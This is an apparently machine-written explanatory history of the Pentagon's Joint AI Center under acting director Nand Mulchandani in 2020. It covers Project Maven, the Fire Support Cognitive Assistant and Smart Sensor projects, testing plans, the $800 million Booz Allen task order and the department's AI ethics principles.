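# Nand Mulchandani at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and the 2020 Debate over Lethal AI

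## Mulchandani and the Joint AI Center in 2020

Nand Mulchandani, a software entrepreneur from Silicon Valley, was acting director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) from 1 June to 1 October 2020. The US Department of Defense had set up the JAIC in 2018 to spread the use of artificial intelligence across the armed services, and in 2022 merged it with several other offices into the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). During Mulchandani's four months, the JAIC was moving its main effort from maintenance and disaster relief to software for combat, helped by a task order to the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton worth up to $800 million. Reporters were asking him whether the military was about to test "lethal" AI.

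### The center and its first projects

The proposal for such an office dated to October 2016, when the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers from business, universities and nonprofits, recommended a central organization for applied AI research, according to GovAI's *JAIC*. Patrick Shanahan, the deputy secretary of defense, created the center by memo on 27 June 2018 and placed it under the Pentagon's chief information officer, Dana Deasy. He gave Deasy 30 days to draw up a first list of "National Mission Initiatives", groups of AI projects that each serve one area of military work, Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) reported. The armed services and defense agencies had to coordinate with Deasy on any AI effort costing more than $15 million a year but kept their own authority over smaller ones.

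The JAIC's coordinating role gave it modest power. Its first director, Air Force Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, told a Senate subcommittee that the center would not control the money for the services' large AI projects or how the services carried them out (Shanahan, 2019, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*). It would press them to share tools, manage data properly and test rigorously. The center was also small. Mulchandani later told Army Sustainment, a US Army logistics magazine, that in the early days it had about 150 people inside an organization of two million.

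Shanahan wanted what he called "early, demonstrable wins", and he started with predictive maintenance for practical reasons. The first project covered the H-60 helicopters of the Army and its special operations units. There was enough data to train an algorithm to predict faults, the center could define in advance what counted as a return on the investment, and the secretary of defense had already ordered the services to get more of their equipment working. For disaster relief, the JAIC could reuse tools from an earlier Pentagon project to help with wildfires and hurricanes. Shanahan described this work to the senators as inspiring and life-saving, and said it would bring in state governments, allies, companies and universities. The JAIC also had an obvious interest in being known for such work because it needed Silicon Valley's help.

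But he told the same senators that the JAIC was planning a substantial initiative for fiscal year 2020 aimed at operations against "peer and near-peer competitors", a Pentagon term mainly for China and Russia. The JAIC was therefore planning its turn to combat more than a year before Mulchandani took over.

Data problems slowed the early projects. Mulchandani told Army Sustainment that much of the maintenance work consisted of cleaning data. His colleagues had to build one algorithm just to interpret handwritten repair notes, which varied from mechanic to mechanic. To predict engine fatigue for the 160th Special Operations Aviation Regiment, they had to download the records from hard drives. Sometimes the Army did not own the data its equipment produced.

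Still, some products reached users. By September 2020, according to the Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Community Growing, Transitioning* (2020), one was predicting engine failures for Special Operations Command and another was helping fire officials in California. A third, Project Salus, began in March 2020 in response to the pandemic and forecast shortages of water, medicine and other supplies for US Northern Command and the National Guard. Mulchandani said it used 40 to 50 data streams to feed 40 to 45 AI models (Lopez, *U.S. Leads in Artificial Intelligence*, 2020). The department described many other JAIC products as "in prototype, in testing, or in production", which could mean anything from a demonstration to a working tool.

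### Project Maven and Google

The JAIC reused tools from Project Maven, an earlier project that shaped how the technology industry saw the center. Maven applied machine learning to drone video so that software could pick out objects that analysts would otherwise have to find by eye. Jack Shanahan had run it from the Pentagon's intelligence office before he moved to the JAIC. Maven was already under way when Patrick Shanahan's founding memo named it the center's first mission initiative, which may explain why some press reports wrongly credit the JAIC with creating it.

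Google signed on to Maven in September 2017. The first contract was worth only $9 million, but the company expected the work to grow to $15 million and eventually $250 million, Breaking Defense reported. When the press revealed the contract in March 2018, employees objected that their work could help the military choose targets for drone strikes. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reported that about 4,000 of them signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and The Intercept (2018) counted nearly a dozen resignations. Bob Work, the former deputy defense secretary who had founded Maven, answered that the same work could save lives by finding terrorists before they attacked or preventing strikes that would kill bystanders. On 1 June, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according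 to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

Patrick Shanahan signed the JAIC's founding memo less than four weeks later. Its first paragraph promises a "strong commitment to military ethics and AI safety", and given the timing, he probably had Google in mind. The department then put Jack Shanahan, the general who had led Maven, in charge of the new center. Two years later, Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI Gains ‘Overwhelming Support’ From Tech Firms* (2020) judged that his history with the project and his decades in uniform had caused some friction with Silicon Valley.

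### The acting director

Mulchandani began his career as a compiler architect at Sun Microsystems, designing software that translates programmers' code into machine instructions. He then co-founded and led several companies, including Oblix, Determina and ScaleXtreme, which he and his partners sold to Oracle, VMware and Citrix respectively. He also held senior jobs at VMware, Citrix and the security firm OpenDNS. This career history comes from the Hoover Institution, the Stanford University research center where he later became a fellow. He joined the JAIC in 2019 as chief technology officer.

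Mulchandani took charge when Shanahan retired. VentureBeat dated the handover to May 2020, but the timeline in the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's own *JAIC Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives June, as does MeriTalk, a government technology outlet that covered his first briefing. According to the timeline, he was filling in until the Senate confirmed another three-star officer. That officer, Marine Corps Lieutenant General Michael Groen, took over on 1 October, and Mulchandani returned to being chief technology officer.

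The known limits on what Mulchandani could decide in the meantime came with the office and would have applied to any director. The JAIC answered to Deasy, did not control the services' projects, and in 2020 still lacked its own authority to buy technology. The largest decisions also predated him. Shanahan had announced the combat initiative in 2019, and the Booz Allen award dated from May 2020. Mulchandani could manage the work under way, and he could explain it in public, which he often did.

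### His public case

Mulchandani's broadest argument, which he made in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Making War A Software Problem* (2020), was that software would decide future wars more than aircraft or tanks would. An armed force can rewrite code much faster than it can upgrade a physical weapon, so the side that treats its problems as software problems can change its tactics sooner and exploit an enemy's weak points before the enemy adapts. He called this "software-defined warfare". Most of his evidence came from business. Cloud companies automatically add servers within seconds when demand jumps, and Goldman Sachs can spot a gap in the market and write a program to exploit it before it closes. Military staff officers, meanwhile, were updating spreadsheets by hand and passing sticky notes because their computer systems could not exchange data.

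"We can't digitize infantry, but we can digitize the information about the infantry," he said, meaning where the ammunition is, how many soldiers are sick, and which units are ready to move. The Pentagon intended to do this through Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a plan to link the sensors, commanders and weapons of all the services. Mulchandani compared JADC2 to the internet, which joined many existing networks. The JAIC's role was to build AI components on top of it.

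The analogy is weak in one respect, because Goldman Sachs does not have an army trying to jam its networks. Anthony Quitugua, a former Marine pilot who now works in cyber security, makes this objection in *Friction, Fog, and Failure in a Software-Defined Force* (2025), where he traces the software-first view partly to the JAIC's leaders in 2020. He argues that in a war with a capable enemy, satellites go down, networks break into pieces, login systems fail without a connection and targeting data goes stale. He adds that more than a quarter of the department's cyber jobs were vacant. These points count against a force that depends on constant connection, but much less against Mulchandani's premise that code is quicker to change than hardware. Quitugua himself accepts that software will shape the next war, but he wants it to run locally when the links are cut. Events in Ukraine have also favored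 the premise. Both Ukraine and Russia now field software that selects targets and directs forces, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. The same analysis treats the United States as having a gap to close.

Mulchandani's colleagues were franker about how far off all this was. At a September 2020 briefing, Col. Brad Boyd, the JAIC's chief of warfighting operations, said the decisive part of military AI would be "all the unsexy stuff", meaning infrastructure and moving and sorting data. Mulchandani joked that the JAIC sometimes became the "joint data and plumbing center".

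He was more confident about industry. At his first press conference, on 8 July, he spoke of "overwhelming support and interest from tech industry" and said the JAIC had contracts with all the major technology and AI companies, including Google. In September, Breaking Defense's *China Is Not Ahead Of US On AI* (2020) reported that more than 3,000 people had signed up for the center's online conference and that Deasy counted over 120 companies as contractors or subcontractors on its AI projects.

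Those numbers show that companies wanted the business, which few people had doubted. A count of vendors doesn't distinguish a firm that cleans maintenance records from one that works on targeting. Google's presence was also less of a reversal than it sounded, since The Intercept had reported in 2018 that the company was not ruling out other military AI contracts. The revolt over Maven had come from employees, and Mulchandani offered no evidence about them. Breaking Defense also doubted that the Pentagon had ready access to American technology, because even willing companies often found its bureaucracy a nightmare.

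Later events support his view of the companies. After the Maven protest, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped the pledge in February 2025. In 2026 it agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. His view of the employees holds up less well. Close to 600 people at Google signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and the number later reached about a thousand. Management went ahead anyway, and former staff told Nolan that layoffs and tighter control of internal communication had taken away the leverage workers had in 2018.

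Mulchandani's view of China was narrower than the headlines suggested. He told reporters in July that leadership in military AI is "inherently application specific and context specific", according to The Washington Times (2020). He conceded that China led the world in facial recognition for surveillance and in analysing Chinese text for censorship, but said the United States led in the military applications that mattered most. In September, his colleagues gave reasons for this claim. Boyd said that nineteen years of continuous combat had given the Americans the best data sets in the world, and Jane Pinelis, the JAIC's head of testing, said China relied on "brute force", with large numbers of people labelling data by hand.

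None of this amounts to a measurement. Boyd admitted in the same briefing that the department failed to collect and sort much of the data it generated. Records of fighting insurgents may also be a poor guide to a war with China. Imbrie, Kania and Laskai (2020) had warned in *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence*, a policy brief from that January, that there is no easy answer to who leads in AI. Mulchandani also called it hard to rank countries in the aggregate, but he then said that the United States was ahead in "sophistication and breadth", which is an aggregate ranking. His strongest argument concerned the American software industry, but Larry Lewis of the research organization CNA had pointed out when the JAIC was founded that a Chinese company could not refuse its government as Google had refused the Pentagon.

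The comparison with China led Mulchandani to say that the JAIC was not investing in facial recognition of any kind, and that the United States did not build systems of universal surveillance because its constitution and privacy laws protect citizens' data. Nothing on the public record contradicts the first statement, but it concerned only one office of about 150 people and would have been false of the whole Defense Department. VentureBeat had reported, while Shanahan was still director, that the department was using facial recognition at scale, and researchers at Georgetown University had found evidence that it had access to state or local face-matching systems, according to the Asia Society. An agency can also use such a system without investing in one. The legal argument is even weaker. Experts told Nolan in 2026 that the government may lawfully buy personal data from brokers and run AI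 over it, which in practice could amount to mass surveillance of Americans.

Mulchandani left the Pentagon in 2022 to become the CIA's first chief technology officer, stayed until June 2025 and then joined the Hoover Institution as a visiting fellow. In September 2022, he and Jack Shanahan, who had by then retired, expanded the argument about software into a CSIS report, *Software-Defined Warfare*. They criticized the department more harshly than Mulchandani had as its spokesman. Magnuson's review of the report, also titled *Software-Defined Warfare*, quotes their verdict that the department was "lagging woefully behind the commercial software industry's state of the art".

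## The Joint Warfighting Operations initiative and its software

By the summer of 2019, the combat work that Jack Shanahan had described to the Senate had the working title "AI for maneuver and fires". Maneuver is the movement of forces in battle, and fires are the artillery, missiles and air strikes that support them. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a post for a Defense Department blog, Shanahan (2019) called it the JAIC's central project for fiscal year 2020, which began that October. He listed six lines of work: combining intelligence with operations, JADC2, shortening the time between detecting a target and firing at it, autonomous and swarming systems, target development, and operations center workflows.

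Shanahan told reporters that the team was still "deep into the problem framing stage" on these lines of work because he had no money for them in fiscal 2019, Breaking Defense reported. He hoped for progress on a couple of them within six months of October, in the form of a "minimum viable product", an early version that troops would use and criticize while developers improved it. Project Maven had started the same way, with a first version that he estimated delivered 50 to 60 percent of the ultimate goal.

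Shanahan's most concrete example was fire support, the shells and air strikes that troops in a fight request from other units. Coordinating a request could take a long time, and he thought a war against a capable enemy might allow only seconds. His team had just obtained tens of thousands of records of real calls for fire from Iraq and Afghanistan. He also expected AI to prevent mistakes. In the 1991 Gulf War, he recalled, an American aircraft fired a radar-seeking missile at what its crew took for an Iraqi air defense unit. The missile hit an American Patriot battery and killed soldiers. He was convinced that AI would have prevented this. Software that compared the target with the positions of friendly units might have done so if it had those positions, but software that only sped up requests would not have.

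WIRED's *The Pentagon's AI Chief Prepares for Battle* (2019) listed faster fire support among what Shanahan called "lower consequence missions", even though the process ends with firing a 155-mm shell. He may have been comparing it with software that recommends which weapons to use, which he expected within about 20 years.

The initiative's lines of work changed as it grew. In January 2020, according to ExecutiveGov, JAIC spokesman Arlo Abrahamson said the project might involve targeting, operations center workflows, command and control, sensors and autonomous platforms. In May, on his last day in charge, Shanahan gave a different list, reported in FedScoop's *Military's AI hub is ready to think about war, Gen. Shanahan says*: JADC2, "Joint Fires" (coordinating the services' weapons), operations in the electromagnetic spectrum to disable communication networks, "Strategic Mobility" (logistics),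 and "Overmatch" (using AI to bring more firepower and ability to bear than the enemy). This list had no separate item for autonomous systems, but "Overmatch" is broad enough to cover almost anything, and the JAIC kept funding autonomy in drones.

The projects under these headings also varied, from office software for a command post to the aiming of a weapon. Defense News reported that officials told a conference in June that the JAIC was studying how to pick out the most important messages headed to commanders, and where to aim a laser on an enemy vehicle to do the most damage.

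By 8 July, when Mulchandani gave his first press conference, joint warfighting was one of six mission initiatives. MeriTalk listed the others as warfighter health, business process transformation, threat reduction and protection, joint logistics (which now included predictive maintenance) and joint information warfare. Mulchandani said that fiscal 2020 spending on joint warfighting was "roughly greater" than spending on the other five combined, but press accounts of the briefing give no dollar figure. *Delivering AI to Warfighters Is Strategic Imperative* (Vergun, 2020) puts the JAIC's whole budget that year at $268 million. The center was also building a shared platform for AI developers, the Joint Common Foundation, outside the six initiatives, so warfighting took the largest share of the initiatives' money but not necessarily half of the total budget.

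### The center's part in JADC2

Suppose an Air Force drone spots a missile launcher, and the nearest weapon that can reach it belongs to the Army. In 2020, each service mostly gathered its own data and sent it up its own chain of command, so someone would have had to transfer the information to the Army manually. Command posts also had many computer systems, which sometimes gave conflicting information. JADC2 would let the data pass directly from the drone to whichever commander could use it.

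Mulchandani described JADC2 as a collection of platforms that the department would connect, "not a single product," according to SDQuebec's *Pentagon AI center shifts focus to joint war-fighting operations* (2020), a reprint from the trade outlet C4ISRNET. Nextgov's *JADC2 tops Pentagon’s artificial intelligence efforts* lists the AI components that the JAIC was to add: data, modeling, training and deployment across every domain of warfare, including cyber.

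The JAIC did much of this work through the Advanced Battle Management System, the Air Force's main contribution to JADC2, which underwent a major test at the start of September. Mulchandani said the center was focusing on connecting intelligence with operations, so that a commander could see something and act on it from the same system, according to SDQuebec's *How does the Pentagon’s AI center plan to give the military* (2020). Deasy acknowledged that the services were in the "early days" of sharing data this way. He said that when an exercise went wrong, people wrote "data" on the whiteboard afterwards.

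The JAIC was therefore writing software for a network that only partly existed. This may be why its best-documented combat tool processed chat messages, which command posts already had in large numbers.

### The Fire Support Cognitive Assistant

The JAIC developed the Fire Support Cognitive Assistant with the Army program office for tactical command, control and communications (PEO C3T) and the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab, which experiments with new equipment and ways of fighting. Mulchandani told reporters that a targeteer, the person who handles requests for artillery and air support, had "10 to 15 different chat windows" scrolling on screen at once, according to Breaking Defense. The targeteer had to read all the messages and work out which ones mattered. The assistant would use natural language processing, software that interprets ordinary written text, to condense and structure the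 messages and highlight the most important ones.

In an invented example of the steps, a platoon leader sends a message that appears in one of twelve chat windows at a brigade command post: "We are at NK 4821 9110. Two gun trucks firing on us from NK 4821 9170. Need artillery." The letters and digits are map references for two points 600 meters apart. In the other windows, people are discussing fuel, a drone crew is reporting the same two trucks, and another company is asking for smoke shells to hide its withdrawal.

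The software recognizes the platoon's message as a call for fire and extracts the target and the locations of both the target and the platoon. It puts these into fixed fields, as on a form, and perhaps attaches the drone crew's report as confirmation. Then it ranks the request above the smoke and the fuel because the platoon is under fire. The fire support officer reads the top entry, checks for friendly troops and civilians near the target, chooses a weapon and gives the order. Mulchandani described only the outline of this process, so the fields and the attached report are guesses.

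A small extraction error could be the most dangerous. If the software swaps the two map references, the screen shows the platoon's own position as the target. The officer can catch the error by opening the original message or by checking the platoon's position on a map. But the tool exists because officers do not have time to read every message, and an officer who comes to trust the summary will check it less often.

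A dropped message is harder to catch. If the platoon writes a minute later that one of its squads has moved up to the trucks, and the software files this as routine traffic, the officer never sees the message that would have stopped the strike and has no reason to look for it. A bad ranking causes harm by delaying support. If the other company was in more danger, but the one battery that was free is now busy with the trucks, that company withdraws without smoke.

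People also make all of these mistakes without AI. Mulchandani's case for the assistant depended on the fact that someone watching twelve windows will miss things. A useful test would compare the same officers handling the same traffic with and without the software, counting wrong locations and missed messages as well as minutes saved. Mulchandani's reported remarks include no error rates.

Mulchandani thought language processing was readier than object recognition, the technology behind Maven, which he considered not yet fit for large-scale use. General Mike Holmes, the head of Air Combat Command, had expressed similar doubts in 2019, saying that Maven's AI was still learning "like your three-year-old" and that he was not ready to rely on it. Mulchandani said language processing had advanced quickly because online advertisers had invested heavily in it. He added that the armed forces run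 on rigid, thoroughly documented procedures, which suit automation. A call for fire is one such procedure, and Shanahan's team had an archive of real calls to learn from.

This is a good reason to start with text, but a weaker reason to trust the result. Advertisers can tolerate software that misreads a sentence because the result is just an ineffective advertisement. Soldiers under fire also abbreviate, misspell and use their own unit's slang. The archive came from two wars against insurgents, and messages from a war with heavy jamming and much larger forces could look different.

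Deasy described a similar tool in a speech on September 10. He said the JAIC was first building decision support for front-line commanders, and named an "operations cognitive assistant" that would speed up decisions through "AI-enabled predictive analytics", as Vergun reported. Prediction is a different task from sorting messages. Such a tool might estimate when a unit will run short of ammunition or where an enemy column will be in an hour, and a commander can't check those estimates against an original message. However, Deasy gave no example, and "predictive analytics" is vague enough that he could have meant a broader version of the fire support tool.

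### The unnamed "tactical edge" project

At the July press conference, Mulchandani also said a joint warfighting project was about to enter testing. He called it "very tactical edge AI", meaning AI that runs with front-line units, often on the equipment itself, rather than in a distant data center. He described it as "probably the flagship project" of the turn to combat. He did not name the project, but he promised it would have human operators and full human control.

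Breaking Defense cited the Fire Support Cognitive Assistant as an example of the center's work immediately after these remarks, and a reader could easily conclude that it was the flagship. C4ISRNET treated the two separately and reported that Mulchandani had not identified the flagship. Nextgov reported that several tactical edge projects would enter testing by 2021 and that he declined to give specifics.

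Another candidate is Smart Sensor, a JAIC project to put AI on board surveillance drones. Munoz reports in *JAIC Smart Sensor plays key role in USAF advanced ISR pod prototype* that Mulchandani discussed it on 10 September. The center's warfighting directorate, the Air Force Research Laboratory and the manufacturer General Atomics had worked together on a computing pod for the MQ-9 drone and had shown it in a live test flight in North Dakota. Abrahamson told Defense Daily that the onboard processing would reduce the data the aircraft had to transmit, because it could send processed results instead of raw video.

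Smart Sensor resembles the unnamed flagship project in that it belonged to the same directorate, ran at the tactical edge and was in testing at about the same time. It fits the promise of full human control less well. GA-ASI (2020), the General Atomics aircraft subsidiary, announced that the JAIC had given it a $93.3 million contract in November 2020 under which onboard AI would recognize objects, control the aircraft's sensors and "direct autonomous flight". If Smart Sensor was the flagship, then the flagship also relied on the object recognition that Mulchandani had called unready for large-scale use, although a prototype on one aircraft is not large-scale use. No available source identifies Smart Sensor as the unnamed project, which could also have been the laser study.

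### Plans for testing

Shanahan had said in May that testing would be paramount because the JAIC's products would become part of the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. He wanted the center to be the "gold standard" for testing, ahead of Silicon Valley. He warned that most AI was still vulnerable to anomalies in its data, including junk that an enemy supplies on purpose. If a tool reads chat messages, for example, an enemy could feed it a false call for fire.

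Boyd, the head of warfighting, and Pinelis, the head of testing, joined Mulchandani at the September briefing and could have explained how this would work. Boyd's reported remarks were about data and infrastructure, and Pinelis's were about how China labels data. The Department of Defense's written account quotes neither of them, but it does quote Mulchandani, who said he wanted "confidence that the systems will work" and would follow ethical and policy guidelines.

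The JAIC said that its testers would perform "algorithm, system, and operational testing on every AI product", under operational conditions and against realistic threats. For the fire support tool, algorithm testing would presumably mean running old messages through the software and counting how often it extracted the right location. System testing would connect it to real chat programs and map displays to check whether any information was lost between them. Operational testing would have officers use it under time pressure, with an enemy interfering, to see whether they made better decisions or only faster ones. Operational testing matters most for the decision to fire, but it is also the most expensive, because it needs troops, a realistic exercise, and enough repetitions to show whether poor results are due to the tool or to chance.

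NIST's *AI Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary Report* records Pinelis saying that AI brings new ways to fail and depends on how good and representative its training data is, and that the military's range of missions makes comprehensive testing even harder. She was also short of testing capacity, and in February 2021 she was planning a contract with several companies to supply testing services to the whole department and help automate parts of the process, according to Edwards (2021), in *JAIC to Issue Multiple Award Contract to Support DOD's AI Testing Needs*. Slides by Pinelis (2021) from a talk that October, more than a year after Mulchandani announced that the flagship was about to enter testing, describe her colleagues as still "inventing new methods" and building tools for working-level testers. Their research topics included attacks by a simulated enemy and how people and machines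 work together, the two areas where a fire support assistant would most need testing.

### What became of the tools

Smart Sensor has the clearest later history. The CDAO continued it after absorbing the JAIC, and on 30 April 2024 the Army's contracting office awarded a further $94.8 million for it, with work due to finish by 31 March 2026, according to GA-ASI (2024). The aim had grown to a system that could fit any aircraft and carry out surveillance autonomously in contested areas. The award shows sustained interest, but GA-ASI still called the system a prototype.

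The two cognitive assistants are much harder to follow, with apparently no public test results for either and no announcement that the department fielded or cancelled them. The way the JAIC worked may partly explain this. Mulchandani told Tadjdeh, in *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Keeps Branching Out*, that the center, which then had 30 projects, existed to get a prototype going and hand it to a customer "for transition and scaling". An Army or Marine Corps program could have taken over the software and renamed it, or let it lapse without a public announcement. Mulchandani also said in the interview that the center would begin with decision support and then "work our way toward things like autonomy", so he did not regard the assistants as the end point.

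Research at the Naval Postgraduate School suggests that the JAIC's tool had probably not spread far among the Marines by 2022, although the research has no known connection to the tool. Runde found that Marine fire support coordinators were still using "old, antiquated, disparate systems", and often passed critical information by voice or marked it on maps by hand. Marine Corps headquarters sponsored the study, which set out to develop a concept for a cognitive assistant and a war game to test its underlying theory. A follow-up paper, *Extending Cognitive Assistance with AI Courses of Action* (Runde and Godin, 2022), was still examining the "initial stages" of handing such tasks from people to machines. The Marines would have had less need for this research if they had already been widely using a working assistant. It is not known what the Army did with the JAIC's tool.

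## The $800 million Booz Allen task order

The JAIC planned to get much of its combat software through a single company. In May 2020, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other federal agencies, placed an order with Booz Allen Hamilton for up to $800 million of work on the Joint Warfighting Operations initiative.

### How the purchase worked

Federal purchasing rules, quoted in GSA's *Small Business GWAC Ordering Guide* (2025), define a task order as "an order for services placed against an established contract". The established contract here was Alliant 2, under which GSA had already selected a pool of technology companies and agreed general terms with them. Any federal agency can describe a job and have companies in the pool compete for it. Defense Daily's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Awards Booz Allen Hamilton $800 Million Deal* gives Alliant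 2's size as $50 billion. Six companies bid for the JAIC's job, according to HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes federal contract data.

The JAIC described what it needed, but the Federal Systems Integration and Management Center (FEDSIM), a GSA office that manages purchases for other agencies, awarded the order. HigherGov lists the Defense Information Systems Agency as the customer, probably because the JAIC's funding was in that agency's budget.

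An agency that buys through another agency normally has to follow the Economy Act, which requires a written finding that buying directly would be less convenient or more expensive. Contracts like Alliant 2 are exempt because they are based on the Clinger-Cohen Act instead, as GSA explains in the text of a related contract.

This arrangement suited the JAIC, a young office that in 2020 still had no authority of its own to buy technology and needed another agency to award the order. FEDSIM had experienced contracting officers, and choosing from an existing pool of companies is usually quicker than running an open competition. The order grew directly out of a partnership the JAIC had formed in September 2019 with GSA's AI Center of Excellence, a team that helps agencies plan technology purchases. But only companies in the pool could bid, and most of those were established government contractors.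 A Silicon Valley start-up, the kind of company the JAIC most wanted to attract, would generally have to take part as a subcontractor.

The order took effect on 8 May 2020, and GSA announced it on 18 May with a statement from Jack Shanahan, who was still the director. Mulchandani took over two weeks later. Some accounts, including Breaking Defense's, date the award to June, probably because Booz Allen Hamilton (2020) did not announce it until 10 June.

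According to the Pentagon's notice, the task order had a base period to May 2021 and option years to May 2025. An option allows the government to buy another year of work on the agreed terms but does not require it to. The JAIC had therefore committed to one year with Booz Allen and could have let the order lapse in any spring after that. The $800 million was the most the government could spend if it used every option in full.

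### What Booz Allen was to do

The notice covers labeling, managing and conditioning data, developing AI products, and the "transition" of finished products into military programs and systems. Labeling means attaching the right answer to each example, such as marking which chat messages are calls for fire, so that software can learn from them. Managing data includes storing it and controlling who can use it. Conditioning means cleaning and reformatting data, which had already taken up much of the JAIC's time in its work with helicopter repair notes. Transition means getting a finished product to run inside equipment that troops already use. Booz Allen's announcement also lists workforce training.

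These terms cover hardware as well as software, and "new and existing fielded programs and systems across the DoD" could include almost anything the armed services own. GSA also wrote of "embedding AI decision-making and analysis at all tiers of DoD operations", which goes further than the decision support that Mulchandani usually described. The phrase may just be loose publicity writing, since none of the listed tasks requires software to make decisions by itself.

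Booz Allen's title was "prime systems integrator". The prime contractor is the company that holds the contract with the government and answers for the whole job. As integrator, it finds other companies to supply the parts and makes the parts work together. For a tool like the Fire Support Cognitive Assistant, Booz Allen might have hired one company to label old messages, another to build the language model and a third to supply a rugged computer for the command post. It would then have had to connect the model to the Army's chat programs, fix whatever broke and deliver a working product. The subcontractors would have had their contracts with Booz Allen and not with the government. (This division of labor is invented, as the public record doesn't show who built the assistant.)

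Mulchandani described the role in similar terms before he became acting director. He told VentureBeat that the JAIC needed help with the "software-hardware interface", such as fitting models onto drones and deploying them on different equipment in many places. Booz Allen's job was to help find the best technology and assemble it, he said, and the JAIC was not relying on the company "to actually build out all the artificial intelligence for us". He said the Joint Common Foundation would be bought separately.

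Boyd, the JAIC's head of warfighting, gave a more practical reason in *The Pentagon's $800M Effort to Embed AI In Decisions in 'All Tiers'*, an article by an unrelated reporter with the same surname. Without an integrator, the JAIC might have had to manage 50 contracts for labeling and similar services, and its staff "would be consumed with contract management tasks". The JAIC then had 172 people, so even if all of them had worked only on managing contracts, there would have been fewer than four people per contract.

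Boyd's argument about workload is convincing, but a single integrator that chooses the subcontractors can favor its own employees and products over better ones from outside. It also learns how the systems fit together, which makes it harder to replace. Booz Allen was already working for the JAIC before it won the order. In October 2019 it announced a project for the center's cybersecurity initiative that included detecting suspicious events on networks (Booz Allen Hamilton, 2019). HigherGov estimates that the order would employ an average of 905 full-time workers, a figure that seems to be calculated from the order's maximum value rather than a head count. Even scaled down to what the government had committed by 2025, it comes to about 540 people, three times the JAIC's staff in 2020.

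The terms of the order gave the government some protection. The official description specifies "open architecture", which means that components connect through published standards, so one that performs poorly can be replaced with another company's. The government could also leave by declining a yearly option, but it would then have had to run a new competition while projects waited. It kept renewing, and by April 2025 the order was in its fifth and final year. It may have renewed because Booz Allen did good work or because the department had become dependent on the company, and the record doesn't show which. The names of the subcontractors and their shares of the money would be better evidence of whether Booz Allen brought in new companies.

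### The ceiling and the money

The $800 million task order averaged $160 million a year over five years. Shanahan told Inside Defense that Congress had given the JAIC $242 million for fiscal year 2020 and that the department was requesting $290 million for 2021. The White House published the same figures. A Defense Department article puts the 2020 figure at $268 million, which may include money that the other figures leave out. An average year of the task order would have taken about two thirds of the center's $242 million budget for 2020, or 55 percent of the 2021 request. The same budget had to pay for the other five mission initiatives, the Joint Common Foundation and the JAIC's own running costs.

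At his July press conference, Mulchandani acknowledged that the order was bigger than the JAIC's budget for the next few years and said the center would not spend all of it, according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon AI center shifts focus to joint warfighting operations* (2020). The first claim roughly holds if "few" means two, because at $290 million a year, the JAIC's entire budget would have taken about two years and nine months to reach $800 million.

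The department's earlier plans had been much smaller. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (March 2019) listed $208.8 million for the JAIC's research and development in fiscal 2020 and $34.1 million in each of the next four years. Those four years total $136.5 million, less than one average year of the task order. The four identical figures look like placeholders, and the 2021 request soon overtook them.

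A ceiling far above the budget costs nothing until someone orders work, and it saves the agency from having to hold a new competition if its budget grows. The disadvantage is mostly bad publicity. Headlines about an "$800 million contract" led readers to think the Pentagon had just spent that much on AI for combat.

By 23 April 2025, two weeks before the order was due to end, the sums in the HigherGov record were as follows.

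| Measure | Amount | Share of the original $800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Most the order could still be worth | $740.2 million | 93% |
| Current value of the award | $583.2 million | 73% |
| Money the government had committed | $443.2 million | 55% |

The $443.2 million committed is the best guide to the order's real size. It averages about $89 million a year, a little over half of what the headline figure implied, so Mulchandani was right that the money would not all be spent. But he could not have known how the later years would go. The JAIC closed in 2022, and the order passed to its larger successor, the CDAO, which the federal record now names. Much of the committed money may therefore reflect the CDAO's choices rather than the JAIC's.

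The order may also have run longer than planned. *Booz Allen Hamilton Inc*, a page on the federal contract data site Award Atlas, lists it at $557.6 million with an end date of 7 November 2025. The date is believable because it is exactly six months after the original end date, and a standard clause in federal service contracts allows an extension of up to six months. The amount is more doubtful. If it is the sum committed, like HigherGov's figure, the government added $114 million in little more than half a year, well above the order's usual pace. Award Atlas may instead be listing the value of the award. Even $557.6 million is only 70 percent of the original ceiling. There is no known announcement of a successor order.

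### The ethical principles in the contract

In February 2020, less than three months before the order began, Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted five ethical principles for AI, based on a list from the Defense Innovation Board:

- Responsible: the department's personnel use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
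- Traceable: the relevant personnel understand the technology and how its makers developed it, with data sources, methods and documentation that others can audit.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness for those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: the department designs systems so that people can detect unintended consequences and can disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves.

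Breaking Defense reported in July that the JAIC was already writing these principles into its contracts, including the one with Booz Allen, although they were "not yet legally binding". Colonel Boyd had said in May that every contract required compliance with them.

The two statements are compatible. The principles were department policy, and no law compelled the department to follow them, but a company that signs a contract is bound by its terms. The clause could therefore have placed a legal duty on Booz Allen without placing one on the Pentagon.

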